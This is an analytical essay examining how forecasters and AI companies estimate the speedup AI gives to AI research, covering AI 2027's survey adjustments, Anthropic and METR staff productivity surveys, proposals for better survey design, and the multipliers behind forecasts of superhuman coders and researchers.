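The panel of figures beside the AI 2027 scenario gives a multiplier of only 1.05 for December 2024. The same reader asked how the team got from 1.2 to 1.05. Lifland wasn't sure of the exact process, but thought they had estimated the panel's numbers mostly independently and then checked them against the survey.

He still thought the two numbers were compatible. The panel counts only the help from AI released after 2023, so it should show a smaller speedup than a survey that also counts AI from 2023. The other answers from at least two respondents also suggested that they had confused faster labour with faster progress. The team gave weight to its own views because it had thought about the question for longer than the respondents.

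Respondents confusing labour speedups with progress speedups can explain only part of the gap. If all five had reported labour speedups, the conversion formula with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 would lower the median from 1.2 to about 1.11. Lowering it further to 1.05 would require AI from 2023 to account for a speedup of about 5%, but Lifland called that AI not particularly useful. If only two of the five were confused, correcting their answers would leave the median between 1.11 and 1.2, depending on which two. The rest of the reduction comes from the team's judgement.

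The reader worried that cutting a 20% speedup to 5% after seeing the answers could hide an important signal. He asked whether a different question would need no correction, or whether the team could set the correction in advance. Lifland replied that it was misleading to think of the change as a 75% reduction. Because the conversion from labour to progress uses powers, he would ask what power of 1.05 gives 1.2. The answer is about 3.7, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.27 in the conversion formula. That is slightly below the range of 0.3 to 0.7 that Greenblatt considers plausible.

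The reader accepted this for people who had reported a pure labour speedup. But anyone who had already allowed for limited compute would have given a lower number, and applying the same correction to it would count the limit twice. Lifland said he would adjust less if respondents explained how they had converted a labour speedup into a progress speedup, and if he could exclude those who had misunderstood the difference between the two.

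This would have been a good rule to set beforehand, but the survey didn't collect those explanations. So the 1.05 is best understood as the team's own estimate, and Lifland says they spent little time on it.

Whether the forecast is 5% or 20% makes little difference to research in 2024, but it affects how far along the scenario the world appears to be. In spring 2025, the reader expected a new survey to produce a median of at least 1.33, and Lifland thought that sounded about right. The panel shows 1.13 for April 2025 and doesn't reach 1.30 until December, so a true multiplier of 1.33 would have put the world about seven months ahead of the scenario. But Lifland expected such surveys to overestimate the multiplier, and he predicted that people outside the leading companies would report higher speedups because their work depends less on compute.

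### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic asks its staff about their productivity as part of deciding whether a new model could automate AI research. For Opus 4.5, it recruited 18 technical staff, mostly from its 30 heaviest users of Claude Code. They spent more than two hours testing the model on their own research tasks and then estimated how much it raised their productivity. The median estimate was a 100% gain (2x), and the mean was 220% (3.2x).

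Before the survey, Anthropic decided that it would rule out the level of automation it was concerned about if the median estimate was below 3x and fewer than half of the participants believed the model could completely replace a junior researcher. The median was well below 3x, and no participant believed the model could do this. The same answers would have failed the test if Anthropic had used the mean instead of the median.

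For Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) surveyed 16 people and deliberately included general researchers and staff who maintain infrastructure. Their estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% again and a mean of 152%. The mean was lower than for Opus 4.5, the older model, probably because the sample contained fewer power users, and such a change in respondents can hide the effect of a better model.

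The Opus 4.6 survey also shows how easily answers can change. Five of the 16 people said that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or probably could within three months. Anthropic contacted all five because this didn't fit some of their other answers. Each either had assumed an easier or different standard or became more pessimistic on reflection. Without the follow-up, Anthropic would have reported 31% agreement. It describes no similar follow-up for the productivity estimates.

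For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive the model made them "relative to zero AI assistance". The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. According to METR (2026), this was a Slack poll of 130 people. In a separate survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so with three more months of work. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations would again lower these numbers, but this time it didn't hold any.

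The survey figures for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are not directly comparable, because the 2.52x for Opus 4.6 is an ordinary mean and the 4x for Mythos Preview is a geometric mean, which is lower whenever the answers differ. If four people answer 1.5, 2, 2 and 8, for instance, the ordinary mean is 3.4, the geometric mean is 2.6 and the median is 2. A commenter on the Redwood Research post divided 4 by 2.52 and concluded that Mythos Preview was 59% better for productivity. But the geometric mean for Opus 4.6 must have been below 2.52, so comparing the two geometric means would show a larger increase. How much of the increase came from the model is still unclear, because the two surveys also differed in who answered and how.

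It is also unclear what respondents meant by productivity. They could have been thinking about old tasks, new tasks or the value of their work. METR guesses that people in Anthropic's surveys compare how long their current tasks take with AI to how long they would take without it. This is uplift on new tasks, which tends to give the highest number.

Anthropic doesn't treat the 4x as a multiplier either. It estimates that overall progress was less than twice as fast.

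Anthropic described the survey in more detail in its system card for Opus 4.7. The blogger thezvi points out in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that this part of the card is about Mythos Preview, so it isn't a new survey about Opus 4.7. On his reading, staff gave Mythos Preview almost even odds of handling ambiguous week-long tasks and thought it could probably handle well-specified ones.

### If the 4x were real

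In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt works out what the 4x figure for Mythos Preview would mean for his forecasts. He writes that if he came to believe in a serial labour acceleration of 4, his median forecast for the automated coder would fall from four years away to about 1.3. Most of this change would come from learning that AI was already much closer to full automation than he had thought, and less from the faster progress itself.

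He considered such a high acceleration very unlikely. He guessed 1.55 for Mythos Preview, with about 1.75 for research engineering alone, and around 1.3 for the earlier Opus 4.5. With an exponent of 0.55, the guesses of 1.55 and 1.3 correspond to multipliers of about 1.27 and 1.16. He stressed that his guesses were imprecise, but believed that well-informed Anthropic employees who had thought about the question in some detail would also give estimates closer to 1.5 than to 4.

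Greenblatt's main criticism was that readers couldn't tell what the 4x meant. When he wrote the post, Anthropic hadn't published the exact question or said how long people spent answering. It was also unclear whether the company's leaders believed the number, although the card says it matches Anthropic's experience of the model. Most outsiders couldn't try Mythos Preview themselves because Anthropic hadn't released it to the public. Greenblatt asked the company to publish the views of key people, such as its chief science officer Jared Kaplan, using a precise definition. He later thanked Anthropic for the additional details in the Opus 4.7 card.

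One commenter suspected that Greenblatt wouldn't believe a high figure from any survey. Greenblatt replied that he also had evidence from talking to Anthropic employees and using the model. Readers can't check that evidence any more easily than the survey, and the employees he talks to may share his views. His estimate of 1.55 is an informed guess without published data to support it.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also gave a much lower number than the staff surveys. In a podcast released on 13 February 2026, which another commenter on the Redwood Research post quotes, he said coding models gave a total speedup of perhaps 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. In the same month, the median participant in the Opus 4.6 survey reported being twice as productive.

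These figures could both be right, since one is about a person's productivity and the other seems to be about the whole company. But with an exponent of 0.55, a serial labour acceleration of 2 would make algorithmic progress about 1.46 times as fast. A progress multiplier of 1.15–1.2 would imply that staff work only about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast, which is close to Greenblatt's guess for Opus 4.5.

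If Amodei meant something like the multiplier, AI 2027's panel wasn't too low after all, since it shows 1.21 for August 2025 and his estimate for that time was about 1.05. It is hard to be sure he meant that, because he didn't define the speedup precisely and talked only about coding models.

### METR's survey of technical workers

METR ran its survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The largest group was 129 academics and PhD students, followed by 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. Most of them came from GitHub, academic directories, the social network X and the professional networks of METR's staff, so the results are weak evidence about the leading AI companies. METR paid about 70% of the participants. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI.

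METR asked about value in several ways because different people find different questions natural. Respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, and what fraction of that value they would have produced without AI in the same time. They also estimated how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them. The medians for these questions ranged from 1.4 to 2, compared with 3 for a question about speed.

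Some differences between the answers suggest that respondents found the questions hard. The question about months and the question about the fraction of value should give equivalent answers, since someone who would have needed two months would have produced half the value in one. But METR found a meaningful gap between them.

The answers about copies should also be higher than the answers about months, because people can't divide work perfectly. Under the square-root rule, someone whose month of work would have taken two months without AI would need about four copies of themselves to replace the AI. METR didn't clearly see higher answers to the question about copies, so respondents may not distinguish between serial and parallel labour acceleration unless the survey explains the difference.

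The answers were at least moderately consistent in other ways, and METR excluded only 10 of the original 359 respondents for poor data. But the same person can exaggerate consistently on every question. To look for this, METR reviewed the seven people who gave at least two value estimates of 10x or more:

- For two of them, METR could see public results of their work and was confident that they had overstated the gain.
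- Two others described AI agents doing things that METR doubted the agents could do.
- One did seem to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was a gain in quantity or speed more than in value.
- The remaining two gave too little information to judge.

METR couldn't confirm a tenfold gain in value in any of the seven cases. The review doesn't show how accurate more typical answers are, since METR chose these people for their extreme estimates. The main results are medians, so removing a few extreme answers wouldn't change them much.

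METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew about METR's earlier trial, in which developers overestimated how much AI helped them, and corrected for this. They could also have corrected too much, or done work that AI helps with less. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If it is right, other respondents may also answer more accurately after learning about the trial, but the survey can't distinguish better judgement from a new bias.

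The median respondent recalled a gain in value of 1.3x for March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026 and expected 2.5x for March 2027. The 2025 estimate relies on memory rather than a survey carried out at the time. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would show whether the gains they report in 2027 match what they now expect.

The last column of this table converts the surveys' answers with the same exponent, 0.55, to make them easier to compare. The conversion treats productivity, value and speed as if they were serial labour accelerations.

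| Survey or estimate | Quantity | Figure | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, November 2024 to March 2025 | Multiplier on algorithmic progress | 1.2 (median) | 1.2, or 1.1 if respondents reported labour speedups |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 | Own productivity, mostly heavy users | 2 (median) | 1.5 |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | Own productivity, broader sample | 2 (median) | 1.5 |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Own productivity compared with no AI | 4 (geometric mean) | 2.1 |
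| METR, early 2026 | Value of own work | 1.4–2 (medians) | 1.2–1.5 |
| METR, early 2026 | Speed on tasks | 3 (median) | 1.8 |
| Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview | Serial labour acceleration | 1.55 | 1.3 |

METR's median for speed is closer to the Mythos Preview result than its medians for value are. This fits METR's suspicion that Anthropic's staff answered in terms of speed, although many of them had a better model than METR's respondents did. For the first half of 2026, the estimates based on value or serial labour acceleration imply a multiplier of about 1.2 to 1.5. This range should get more weight than the higher figures, because value and serial labour acceleration are closer to the correct input to the conversion formula. It still assumes that people judged their gains correctly, and that gains inside the leading companies are similar to those METR found, mostly outside them.

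### Designing a better survey

The question should define the comparison so clearly that two people who agree about the facts would give the same answer. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed. For the multiplier, the value in question has to be algorithmic progress. A question about serial labour acceleration could read:

> Imagine that staff at the company can't use AI released after 2022 to do research, but can still run experiments on newer models. Everyone has had time to adjust, and the compute for experiments stays the same. How many times as fast would all staff have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, for the company's algorithms to improve as quickly as they do now?

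The cut-off date can be different, but it has to appear in the question and beside the result. Respondents should be told that their colleagues would lose AI too.

The survey should then ask for the multiplier directly, as the number of weeks the same company would need, without AI and at its normal working speed, to make the algorithmic progress it now makes in one week. Comparing the two answers shows whether a respondent understands the difference between labour and progress. Someone who gives 2 for both has assumed that compute doesn't limit research at all. Someone who gives 2 for labour and 1.4 for progress is using an exponent of about 0.49, which the interviewer can ask them to defend. AI 2027 could have used this check to identify individual confused answers instead of lowering the overall result.

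Respondents should also explain their numbers, starting with what they used AI for last week. They can say which of that work they would have skipped without AI, how useful it was, and how long they spent waiting for experiments. These details help surveyors spot low-value tasks and bottlenecks that respondents forgot. Anthropic's experience with Opus 4.6 suggests following up in conversation with every respondent, because following up only with those who gave high answers would push the average down.

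It also helps to wait until staff are used to a new model before asking them. A commenter on the Redwood Research post noticed that people at first think of the tasks the model has just made much faster, not the tasks that now hold them up. Similarly, in the first weeks of internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic heard several claims that the model had independently made a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up, the contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed, or different in kind.

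#### Managers or well-informed staff

METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity at the company, because they are closer to being experts on whether AI tools are worth the money. Managers also see what a whole team produces, so they are more likely to notice if ten people each finish more code but the team gets no more experiments done. However, managers may know less about how the work gets done, and one who has argued for spending more on AI has a reason to believe it works.

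Greenblatt cares most that respondents know exactly what each kind of uplift means and are interested in forecasting AI, and he would much prefer the views of such employees to an unbiased sample. AI 2027's survey supports him. If two out of five researchers at leading companies confuse labour with progress, asking a thousand more would make the average more precise, but it would still mix answers about labour with answers about progress.

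But people who follow AI forecasting closely are also likely to have read the same posts. Ten employees who have all seen Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55 may give answers close to 1.5 that are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

The main estimate of the multiplier should come from managers and researchers who pass the check on labour and progress, because understanding the question matters more here than representing every employee. A random sample of staff can show whether this group is unusual. Both groups would answer the same questions before and after reading an explanation of the terms. If the explanation brings the two groups' answers closer together, confusion probably caused most of the difference. If the gap remains, the informed group may work on different tasks or hold different beliefs about AI, and the survey should report the two groups' results separately.

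Companies could survey their own staff, but they have an interest in the result. Greenblatt would like outsiders to survey or interview employees, managers and leaders in a standard way across companies. Chan and colleagues likewise suggest that third parties design the surveys. The comparable surveys of engineers and researchers that METR lists all come from Anthropic or METR itself. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind used the same questions, differences between the companies would be easier to interpret.

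#### Fixing the conversion in advance

Before seeing any answers, the organisers should decide which average to use, which answers to exclude and how to convert labour into progress. For example, they could commit to using the median and an exponent of 0.55, with a range of 0.3 to 0.7 for the exponent. If the median serial labour acceleration were 1.5, they would report a multiplier of 1.25, with a range of 1.13 to 1.33 reflecting uncertainty about the exponent.

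The organisers should also publish the direct answers about the multiplier, unconverted, since those respondents have already accounted for compute. If the direct median was 1.4, it would lie outside the range, and readers could see that respondents either expect labour to matter more than the formula assumes or haven't allowed enough for compute. If the organisers still believe that 1.1 is closer to the truth, they can publish it as their own estimate next to the survey's result, with their reasons, so that readers can see how much of the difference comes from judgement.

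## Estimating the multiplier for AI systems that do not exist yet

Lab staff who estimate today's multiplier can compare working with AI to their memory of working without it, but nobody has worked with a superhuman coder or a superhuman AI researcher. Forecasters therefore describe a company that has these systems and ask researchers, or themselves, how fast the company would make progress. They usually split the question into parts that are easier to judge and multiply the answers, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did for AI 2027's milestones.

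### Five guesses behind the superhuman coder

An SC makes coding very fast but doesn't add any compute. Its multiplier therefore depends on how much more a company could learn from the same chips if coding took almost no time. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed a range for each of four benefits and one drawback:

| Effect | Guessed range | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Giving most of the compute to the best project | 1.5–3 | 2.12 |
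| Running smaller experiments | 1.2–2 | 1.55 |
| Wasting less compute | 1.2–2 | 1.55 |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1–1.5 | 1.28 |
| Blind spots that all copies of the AI share | 0.8–1 | 0.89 |
| All five multiplied | | 5.8 |

The geometric midpoint is the square root of the low end times the high end, which is the natural middle for factors that multiply.

The first row has the largest effect. Companies now divide their chips among many teams, partly because each team spends so much time coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that the best team gets 20% of the compute. Giving it all the compute would make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would be mostly idle while the team coded its next experiment. With SCs, the next experiment would be ready almost at once, so five times the compute could make the team about five times as fast. SCs would also waste less compute,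 because they could check every experiment for bugs beforehand and watch it as it runs. At present, even medium-sized experiments often run overnight with nobody watching.

Their simulation gives a 90% range of 3.4 to 10 for the product. This is much narrower than the range of 1.9 to 18 from multiplying all the low ends and all the high ends, because the simulation treats the five errors as independent, so some cancel out. But the same two people made all five guesses, and if they overestimate the value of cheap coding in one row, they probably do so in others. They say their real uncertainty is larger than the simulation's.

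Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on a multiplier of 5. They thought the true number could be higher because SCs would also help somewhat with choosing experiments. But the same method gave a number they didn't believe when they extended it to the SAR.

### A decomposition that gave 417

For the SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied the SC's multiplier by seven more guesses. Five cover the same kinds of effect as before, mostly with wider ranges. The other two cover research taste, with a factor of 2 to 8 for putting far more thought into each decision and a factor of 1.5 to 5 for better judgement. The midpoints of the seven multiply to about 74, so an SC multiplier of 5 gives an SAR multiplier of about 370. Their simulation gives 417, with a 90% range of 130 to 1,900.

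Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected this estimate because it felt too high, and chose 25 after trying two other methods. Their estimate of 5 for the SC comes from the method they rejected, so there is reason to distrust it too. If the method's original SC figure of 5.8 is too high in the same proportion on a logarithmic scale, it should shrink to about 2.6. With the calendar-time formula used earlier, the step from SC to SAR would then take about 0.6 years instead of 0.4. This correction is crude because the two taste factors, which are the most speculative, appear only in the SAR's list. Still, Kokotajlo and Lifland's small reduction from 5.8 to 5 may not be enough.

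### Building up from answers about compute

Their next method starts with a simpler company, where every employee works 30 times as fast but nothing else changes. Each employee then has a thirtieth as much compute per hour of their own working time. If a researcher today would progress at a fraction $f$ of their normal pace with a thirtieth of the compute, this company would progress $30f$ times as fast as it does now.

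Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated $f$ using two informal polls. On Twitter, 185 people said how much faster their research would go with ten times as much compute. About 26% expected to go less than 20% faster and 37% expected to go more than twice as fast, with the rest in between. On Slack, six AI safety researchers gave median estimates of 1.18 times as fast with ten times as much compute and 0.6 times as fast with a tenth as much.

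Only the last number is directly relevant here. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered it from 0.6 to 0.4 because they thought researchers at leading companies depend more on compute than safety researchers do. They then extended it from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth by assuming that each tenfold cut slows research by the same factor:

$$f = 0.4^{\log 30/\log 10} = 0.4^{1.477} \approx 0.26.$$

Kokotajlo and Lifland give the same formula but miscalculate the result as 0.22. With the correct value, staff who work 30 times as fast would speed up progress by a factor of 7.7, not the 7 in the forecast.

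Three adjustments turn this company into one with SARs:

- It has 30 times as many workers as well as faster ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess a further factor of 3, with a range of 1.5 to 6, after listing what the extra workers could do.
- Every worker is as good as the company's best. This adds a factor of 2.5, the square root of the 6.25 from their survey of eight friends, because they assume that a real company's mixture of abilities already captures half of the gain on a logarithmic scale.
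- The workers are mostly copies of each other and may share blind spots. Kokotajlo and Lifland call their range for this, 0.25 to 0.95, a wild guess. Its midpoint is 0.49.

With 7 as the starting point, the product is about 26. Correcting the arithmetic raises it to 28, a small change compared with the 90% range of 8 to 139.

The decision to lower 0.6 to 0.4 matters much more. The assumption about tenfold cuts is equivalent to the Cobb-Douglas conversion formula, so each answer about compute corresponds to a value of the exponent $a$:

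| Pace with a tenth of the compute | Exponent $a$ | Progress with staff 30 times as fast | Multiplier for the SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (the lowest answer on Slack) | 0.30 | 2.8x | 10 |
| 40% (Kokotajlo and Lifland's adjustment) | 0.60 | 7.7x | 28 |
| 60% (the median on Slack) | 0.78 | 14x | 52 |

The adjustment roughly halves the result and brings the exponent close to Greenblatt's best guess of 0.55. The reason for it is sensible, but the number 0.4 comes from the forecasters, not the people they polled.

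The Slack answers also give a reason to doubt the extrapolation to a thirtieth of the compute. Under Cobb-Douglas, if a tenth of the compute makes research 1.67 times slower (1/0.6), ten times the compute should make it 1.67 times faster. The respondents' median estimate was only 1.18. If losing compute slows research much more than gaining it speeds research up, labour and compute are complements, and each further cut does more damage than the last. A CES function that fits both medians has an elasticity of about 0.64. With a thirtieth of the compute, it gives a pace of 38% of normal, compared with 47% under Cobb-Douglas. Six answers are too few to establish an elasticity, but they suggest a smaller multiplier.

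Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed about the starting value. AI systems don't sleep, so a worker that thinks 30 times as fast as a person might do 60 or 100 times as much work. Lifland would have raised the starting value from 7 to about 10 for this reason, which would make the total about 37. Kokotajlo kept 7, partly because the poll question was about a tenth of the compute and he didn't want to extrapolate to a hundredth.

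### Interviews about thirty fast copies of everyone

The remaining estimate for the SAR relies on March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports the results. The interviewees imagined that AIs had taken over all the work at their company, with 30 copies of each employee, each as able as that employee but 30 times as fast. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would have extra compute to run the copies.

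The interviewers asked each researcher to think of a large project they had worked on for at least a month and estimate how long it would take in this scenario. They then asked whether the copies could add value in other ways, such as by doing the project to a higher standard. One researcher expected well-tested code and a log of what the team had learned from every experiment. None of the published estimates includes a number for quality, so better research affects the results only to the extent that interviewees considered it in their other answers.

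The interviewers then asked how long the next 3, 10 and 30 years of normal progress in the whole field would take. Like the multiplier, this question compares times, but it concerns overall progress. Finally, they asked about four ways to get more out of limited compute: experiments without bugs, better designed experiments, smaller experiments and better division of resources.

| Researcher | Speedup of one project | Speedup of overall progress | Four efficiency gains multiplied |
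|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x | 1.5x for 3 years' progress, 3x for 30 years' | 1.9x |
| 2 | 2x to 10x | 3.3x for 5 years' | Mostly answered in words |
| 3 | 8x to 11x, possibly much more | 20x for 60 years' | About 2,800x |
| 4 | 10x | 10x for 3 years', about 3x for 10 years' | Partly answered in words |
| 5 | No estimate | 3x for 3 years', 5x to 10x for 10 years' | 1.5x |

The last column uses the geometric midpoint wherever a researcher gave a range.

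Most interviewees thought the main limit was the time experiments take to run. They disagreed about the extent to which better judgement could make up for this. One thought that designing experiments almost perfectly wouldn't be much better than what competent researchers already do. Another suspected that a few experiments are far more valuable than the rest, and that the copies would run more of those.

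They also doubted that small experiments could always replace large ones. For instance, training a model on human feedback works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. A company that tested the idea only on small models might wrongly drop it.

#### Why the parts don't match the whole

Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate a logarithmic mean of about 5 for the interviewees' direct answers about overall progress. When they multiply each person's answers about the separate efficiency gains, the mean is 14. They find this difference unsurprising, since the questions were so uncertain and the interviewees had little time to think.

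More specifically, most of the answers about efficiency gains referred only to the experimental part of a project, so multiplying them doesn't give the speedup for the whole project, let alone for the field. The gains also overlap. One interviewee's definition of a bug included a team running an experiment and then realising that it had asked the wrong question. Better experiment design would prevent the same mistake, so multiplying the gain from fewer bugs by the gain from better design counts that benefit twice.

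But most of the gap comes from Researcher 3, who expected that dividing resources better would make a project 10 to 100 times as fast. This person's four answers multiply to about 2,800, compared with a direct answer of 20. If Kokotajlo and Lifland used similar midpoints, leaving out Researcher 3 would lower the mean product from 14 to about 3.7. The mean direct answer would fall to about 3.5. Researcher 5's product is lower than their direct answers. The interviews are therefore weak evidence that people generally overestimate when they multiply separate factors.

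#### From 5 to 24

Kokotajlo and Lifland double the direct answer of 5 because algorithms account for only about half of overall progress. They then multiply by the same 2.5 as before because SARs are all as good as the best researcher. Their simulation gives 24, with a 90% range of 5 to 112.

The doubling is a good approximation here. Strictly, an overall speedup of 5 requires algorithmic progress to go 9 times as fast, for a total of about 22. The choice of average has a larger effect. Using each person's shortest period, the median answer about overall progress is 3.3. Doubling that and multiplying by 2.5 gives about 17.

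Forethought notes that the interviewers found all five interviewees through their own professional networks, and that the five probably represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. The interviewees pointed out that a company with so much AI labour would use some of it to earn money and buy more chips, an effect the multiplier excludes.

### Whether 26 and 24 support each other

Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that two methods gave almost the same answer, and this agreement is their main reason for choosing 25. It is less impressive when the steps are side by side:

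| Step | From the compute polls | From the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| 30 copies of every employee, each 30 times as fast | 7 × 3 = 21 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Everyone as good as the best | × 2.5 | × 2.5 |
| Copies share blind spots | × 0.49 | Not applied |
| Result | 26 | 24 (25 before simulation) |

The 2.5 in both columns comes from the same eight friends. If it is wrong, both results are wrong by the same factor, so their agreement is no evidence for the 2.5. Only the estimates in the first row come from separate evidence, and they differ by a factor of two.

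The results match because Kokotajlo and Lifland apply a penalty for blind spots in only one column. The interviewees had imagined copies of every employee, who would be as diverse as the present staff. Replacing them all with copies of a few excellent researchers should therefore reduce diversity as much as it does in the other column. With the same penalty, the interview result would be about 12. Without the penalty in either column, the interview result would be about 25 and the other about 52.

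Forethought's growth model uses nearly the same quantity as the first row of the table. Its formula gave about 15, and its final median was 8. With the table's 10 and 21, the estimates range from 8 to 21 before any adjustment for quality. Multiplying by 2.5 and 0.49 gives roughly 10 to 26 for the SAR. AI 2027's 25 is near the top of that range, though a forecaster who isn't worried about blind spots could defend a number twice as high.

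#### Imagining a slower company

Most people find it hard to picture a company whose staff think 30 times as fast. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* suggests imagining the opposite, a lab with the same total compute as today's labs but far fewer researchers and much less time. Someone who thinks this lab would make much less algorithmic progress than today's labs should also expect many fast automated researchers to make much more.

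Suppose a lab's staff would make an eighth as much progress if they worked at a thirtieth of today's speed. Applying the same exponent to a speedup implies that they would make eight times as much progress if they worked at 30 times today's speed.

However, this assumes that gains and losses of the same size have equal effects. A person could believe, without contradiction, that slow staff would waste most of a lab's compute and that very fast staff would soon be stuck waiting for compute. The Slack poll shows the same kind of asymmetry for compute.

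### From 25 to 250 and 2,000

Nobody asked researchers about systems beyond the SAR. To estimate the multiplier for the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolated from the gap between median and best human researchers. The step from SAR to SIAR is twice the size of that gap, so they squared the eight friends' factor of 3.25 for research taste, which gives about 10.6. They rounded this to 10 and multiplied it by the SAR's multiplier of 25 to get 250.

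The calculation squares the survey's answer, which magnifies any error in it. A taste factor of 2 would give a multiplier of 100, and a factor of 5 would give 625. Lifland's estimate for the closest equivalent in the AI Futures Model was 4 in August 2026, up from 3.7, partly because of an unpublished test of AI research taste. Using 4 here would give a multiplier of 400.

For artificial superintelligence, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated a gap 1.25 times as large as the one between SAR and SIAR. This would multiply the SIAR's multiplier of 250 by 10^1.25, or about 18, to give about 4,400. Because they expected returns to research effort to fall, they reduced the 18 to 8, which gives 2,000.

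That reduction is hard to justify, because the human-only years already account for falling returns. But restoring the 4,400 would only shorten the last step from about 0.16 years to 0.12, so the 10^1.25 is a bigger concern. It is based on the assumption that better taste keeps producing the same percentage gains far beyond the level of any researcher who has ever lived.

Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that people's research taste varies widely and shows no sign of levelling off at the top, so the best humans are probably far from the limit. This is a reason to expect AI to exceed the best humans, but not to expect any particular multiplier.

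### Lower speedups before full coding automation

AI 2027's companion forecast also needed multipliers for the years before the superhuman coder (SC), so it assumed that an AI halfway to SC, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, is also halfway to the SC's multiplier on a logarithmic scale. For example, if the multiplier starts at 1.1 and reaches 5 at SC, it would be about 2.3 at the halfway point.

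The AI Futures Model of December 2025 gives much lower values for this period. About half of the difference comes from a bug in the old interpolation, and the rest from the choice of method. In the new model, AI automates an increasing share of coding tasks. Automating the first half of them helps only a little, because people still have to do the other half.

The model replaces one guess about the SC with several guesses about how research works, which can also be very uncertain. For example, the group's 90% range for how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201.

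### Extrapolating the gain in coding speed

The original AI Futures Model used METR's time horizons to predict when the automated coder would arrive. A time horizon is the length of coding task, measured by how long it takes people, that AI can complete with a given reliability. But nobody knows what time horizon AI would need to replace all of a company's coders. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thought was needed from three years to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This and other changes moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

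In August 2026, AI Futures Project added a method based on coding uplift. It subtracts 1 from the uplift, so that no help counts as zero, and assumes that the remaining gain doubles at regular intervals. If the uplift is $U_0$ today and has to reach $U_{AC}$ for an automated coder, and the gain doubles every $d$ months, the wait is

$$d \times \log_2\frac{U_{AC} - 1}{U_0 - 1} \text{ months.}$$

Kokotajlo's medians are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive around May 2028. The date depends on all three inputs:

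| Inputs | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Required uplift of 32 instead of 20 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4 instead of 2 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |

The required uplift matters least because an error in it changes only the last fraction of a doubling. The full model implies a required uplift of 32, but AI Futures Project expects the true value to be somewhat lower.

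To estimate the present uplift, Kokotajlo considered the 4x from Anthropic's survey about Mythos Preview and Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for all research labour. He treats 1.04, the low end of a METR result, as roughly a lower bound. METR (2026) considers that result biased downwards because developers who expected the most from AI were less likely to take part.

#### Where the doubling time comes from

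The doubling time rests on two Anthropic surveys. Heavy users of Claude Code reported a median uplift of 1.25 for Sonnet 4.5, and seven months later staff reported a geometric mean of 4 for Mythos Preview. The gain above 1 rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. Mythos Preview was unusually capable for its release date, so AI Futures Project instead used the date when the long-term trend would have reached the same capability. This lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months because Lifland and Greenblatt, whose judgement he respects, thought growth was slower.

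Two surveys are a poor basis for a trend, especially when they use different averages and different kinds of respondents. Anthropic's surveys for the two models in between both had a median of 2. Across the four surveys, the gain appears to have quadrupled, stopped growing and then tripled, which doesn't look much like steady exponential growth.

AI Futures Project accepts that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this matters only if the bias is growing. That is correct if people exaggerate the gain by a constant factor, since the factor cancels when one gain is divided by another. But there is good reason to expect the bias to grow, because better coding agents lead people to take on more Cadillac tasks, which inflate answers about time saved. If the 1.25 was accurate and the true uplift with Mythos Preview was 2, the gain only quadrupled. The corrected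 doubling time would then be about six months, and the automated coder would arrive in late 2028.

#### Agreement between methods, again

The August update also extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company and keeps time horizons as another option. All three methods give similar dates for the automated coder. Kokotajlo found this striking and became somewhat more confident in the result.

As with the two estimates for the SAR, it matters how independent the methods are. They use different kinds of data (revenue, time horizons and staff surveys), but each forecaster chose the parameters for all three, including the revenue and time-horizon thresholds, which are largely guesses. AI Futures Project admits that its members may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at results while choosing. Lifland did see the results of the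 simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

A reader of the update raised the more basic objection that coding uplift measures how much faster people work with AI, while an automated coder has to work without people. AI that can do nothing alone would produce nothing if the company dismissed its coders, however much it had sped them up.

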